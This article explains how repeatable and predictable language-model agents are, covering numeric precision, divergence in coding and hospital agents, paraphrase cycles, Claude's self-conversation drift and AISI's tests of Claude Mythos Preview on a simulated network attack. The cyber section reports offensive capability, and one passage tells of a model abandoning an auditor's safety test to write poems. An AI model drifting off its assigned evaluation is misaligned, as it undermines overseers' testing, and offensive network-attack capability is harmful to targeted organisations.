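| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

In BF16, the score varied about as much as the percentage of heads in 30 independent coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The measured standard deviation is uncertain by about a fifth because it comes from only 12 combinations. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although over 90% of the answers differed somewhere.

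Running a model in FP32 doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues cut the memory by a third by storing the parameters in 16 bits and calculating in 32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers then diverged. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that slows the model by less than 4%, but it reduces the differences between formats and does not eliminate them.

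Even if identical requests always got the same answer, that would not make answers predictable, because a slightly reworded request could still tip a near-tie the other way.

### How one token can change the outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how such differences develop in agents that repair software. They tested three models, each with two control programs and two temperatures, one of them zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on each of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

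The runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their text. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file and inserted its repair in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

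Nevertheless, the share of tasks solved was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points across the ten repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one control program from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The agent's choice of tools can also be more predictable than its words. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, at a temperature of 1 and with simulated tools that always behaved the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the inputs to the tools. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched exactly. When runs diverged, 60% of the divergences occurred in the first two steps, and Yagubyan recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three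 tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge.

In Yagubyan's tasks, variation in the inputs did not predict failure, because many of the variations were harmless, such as a name capitalised differently. Variations can matter more in medicine. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 simulated hospital tasks five times each, with two small models and two temperatures. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, there were 43 tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one run, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the runs recorded different doses, values or tests. In 22 of the 43, the score did not reveal the differences because the benchmark failed every run.

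Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that their rates don't generalise to other models. They also found that greedy decoding was exactly repeatable on their own machines. This fits Thinking Machines' explanation if no other users' requests were changing the batch size.

### Rewriting the same text

Some loops become more regular over time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each model saw only the latest version. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms. For example, GPT-4o-mini kept switching between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

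Wang and colleagues measured this two-step cycling by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. They counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to the length of the text, and subtracted the average from 1. An exact two-step cycle scores 1. In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. An ordinary paraphrase in their tests changed about 68% of the text, so texts that didn't return to earlier wording would score roughly 0.3.

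The cycle is surprising only in how early it starts and how short it is, since any fixed rule that maps a finite set of texts to itself must eventually repeat. If a rule sent each of a million possible paraphrases to a randomly chosen one, the first repeat would take about 1,250 rounds on average. The shortest possible cycle has two steps, because a paraphrase has to differ from its source. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version, so that the new text had to differ from two others, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

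However, the method makes cycles more likely, because in each round the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern. Swapping some words after each round also weakened it, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.62. But the cycle persisted at higher temperatures, with different prompts and even when the program switched between four models.

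A paraphrase roughly preserves the meaning of its source, so a sentence about the filibuster and one about football end up in different cycles, and a reader can still tell from the fifteenth version what the first was about. Repeated paraphrasing therefore does not lead to the same long-run distribution from every starting sentence.

### Conversations that drift to the same theme

A different regularity appears when two copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's tests) that long conversations drifted towards the topic of consciousness and then towards spiritual themes, with profuse thanks and strings of emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to the card, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, nobody had intentionally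 trained the model to do this, and other Claude models did it too.

How often Claude Opus 4 reaches the spiritual state depends on the setting and on what counts as reaching it. *Claude 4*, a secondary guide to the model, puts the rate at 90–100% for open-ended conversations, but this may include any talk about consciousness. In automated safety tests where the model had a specific task or role, it reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. IFLScience describes one of these in which an AI auditor was supposed to elicit dangerous behaviour, but late in the conversation the model began writing poems and signing them with a Sanskrit word for Buddha.

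The theme also varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model and varied opening instructions:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself | about 50% |

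So we can predict the likely topic better from the model's version than from the opening words, although nobody could predict the thirtieth message. Evidence from other models is less clear. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied groups of models that converse with one another. Each run at temperature zero began with new names for the participants, and the conversations still differed between runs, so a small difference at the start may have a lasting effect.

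The counts also don't justify calling the spiritual theme an attractor. An attractor would draw a conversation back after somebody changed the subject, and the counts don't show whether this happens. The 13% figure also doesn't show what would happen in longer conversations. If the chance of entering the spiritual state were the same at every turn, the share would rise to about 75% after 500 turns, but it could stay at 13% if only certain kinds of conversation can lead there.

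### Do Lyapunov exponents apply to text?

Strictly, language-model agents do not have a Lyapunov exponent, because the exponent is the growth rate of an infinitely small difference and two texts can't differ by less than one token. A deterministic program that keeps a limited amount of text must also end in a cycle. The same is true of a computer simulation of the logistic map, but the simulation approximates a continuous system that can be chaotic, while text does not approximate anything continuous.

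An exponent reported for a language model therefore has to describe something other than the text itself:

- It may describe the model's internal numbers, which are continuous. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* calculates exponents for a simplified component of this kind. They show how the component amplifies small changes, but not whether an agent will choose a different action.
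- It may describe the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This distance depends on the embedding used and soon stops growing. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.8 in ten turns and stays there, the estimated exponent is 0.28 per turn over ten turns but 0.028 over a hundred.

Bjarnason and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both report the position of the first token that differs between two runs, which is a waiting time rather than a growth rate. If the program samples at random, all these measures also depend on whether the two runs use the same random draws, as with the two copies of the particle between two valleys.

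Rounding errors in text generation also behave differently from errors in a chaotic system. FP32 rounds about 65,000 times more finely than BF16. On the doubling dial, this would delay the divergence of two paths by 16 steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, switching from BF16 to FP32 reduced the share of answers that diverged from over 90% to 2.2%. Every error on the dial keeps growing, but a rounding error affects the text only if it changes which token is chosen. A more useful prediction horizon for an agent is therefore the typical number of tokens before a near-tie between candidate tokens is decided differently. The texts differ after that point, but the outcome may still be the same.

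### Growing contexts and moving environments

In theory, sampling can give a language model exactly one long-run distribution over texts. Suppose that the model reads only the last L tokens, writes forever and receives no outside input. At any temperature above zero, every token has a positive probability, so the model can get from any text of L tokens to any other in L steps. The texts form a Markov chain with finitely many states, and the effect of the starting text fades over time. But the effect could last far longer than any real run. If a model that is repeating itself has a one-in-a-million chance per token of breaking out, it will repeat itself for a million tokens on average. Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens, which removes the guarantee of a single long-run distribution.

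Most agents don't satisfy these assumptions. Both of Bjarnason and colleagues' control programs keep the whole context, so it grows at every step and the same state never recurs. No distribution over contexts can therefore be invariant. A property of the text, such as its topic, could still stabilise, but only if the model's behaviour stops depending on the length of the context. Other control programs shorten or summarise old text, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of doing so to future work.

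The environment may not settle either. An agent that deletes a file or sends an email cannot return to the earlier state, and other people change the same websites and databases. If the other users are programs that learn, they can also add the kind of chaos that arose on the two roads. An average measured last month may therefore no longer describe how the agent and its environment interact.

For a run of limited length at a temperature above zero, the probability of every text changes smoothly with the model's parameters θ, so the success rate has a derivative with respect to θ, though it can be very large. If retraining changes the distribution of each token by a total variation distance of 0.0001, the differences over 10,000 tokens can add up to 1, the maximum total variation distance. At temperature zero, the success rate can jump, because a tiny change in θ can reverse a near-tie between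 the most likely tokens.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the task, doing so in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

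The observed success rate is 30%, but the true rate p could be quite different. If the attempts are independent, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/10). Wilson's 95% interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed 0.3. Solving for the two ends gives 11% and 60%. More attempts would narrow the interval slowly:

| Successes | Attempts | 95% interval |
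|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Three successes prove that the model can finish this task. They also help predict whether it will succeed at least once in repeated attempts. If its true success rate is 11%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 70%, and if the rate is 60%, at least one success is almost certain. But three successes are not enough to forecast the next attempt or to rank the model against a similar one.

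The interval covers only chance variation within this test. AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for triggering alerts, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit.

The success rate on a long task can be very sensitive to such conditions. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability s and the first failure ends the attempt. A success rate of 30% over 32 steps then requires s = 96.3%. If defenders lowered s to 90%, the success rate would fall to 3%. This is only a rough model, since at s = 96.3% it predicts an average of 18 completed steps instead of 22.

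The software around the model also affects what an agent does. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one control program and 34.9% with the other. The hospital benchmark used by Bellibatlu and colleagues returns success messages for orders without sending them to the record system, which would have rejected some. A real system would return an error for those orders, and the agent might correct its mistake or make a new one.

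An agent's average success rate over many tasks also does little to predict its success on any one of them. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt with one control program. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, those shares would be 88% and 0.5%, so the agent could solve some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

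Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeating the whole benchmark when comparing two agents by their average scores. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between repetitions and D is the difference to be detected, each agent needs about 16σ²/D² repetitions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With a typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes about nine repetitions per agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36.

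A success rate also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same task in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. If both versions had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had never completed, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the first result.
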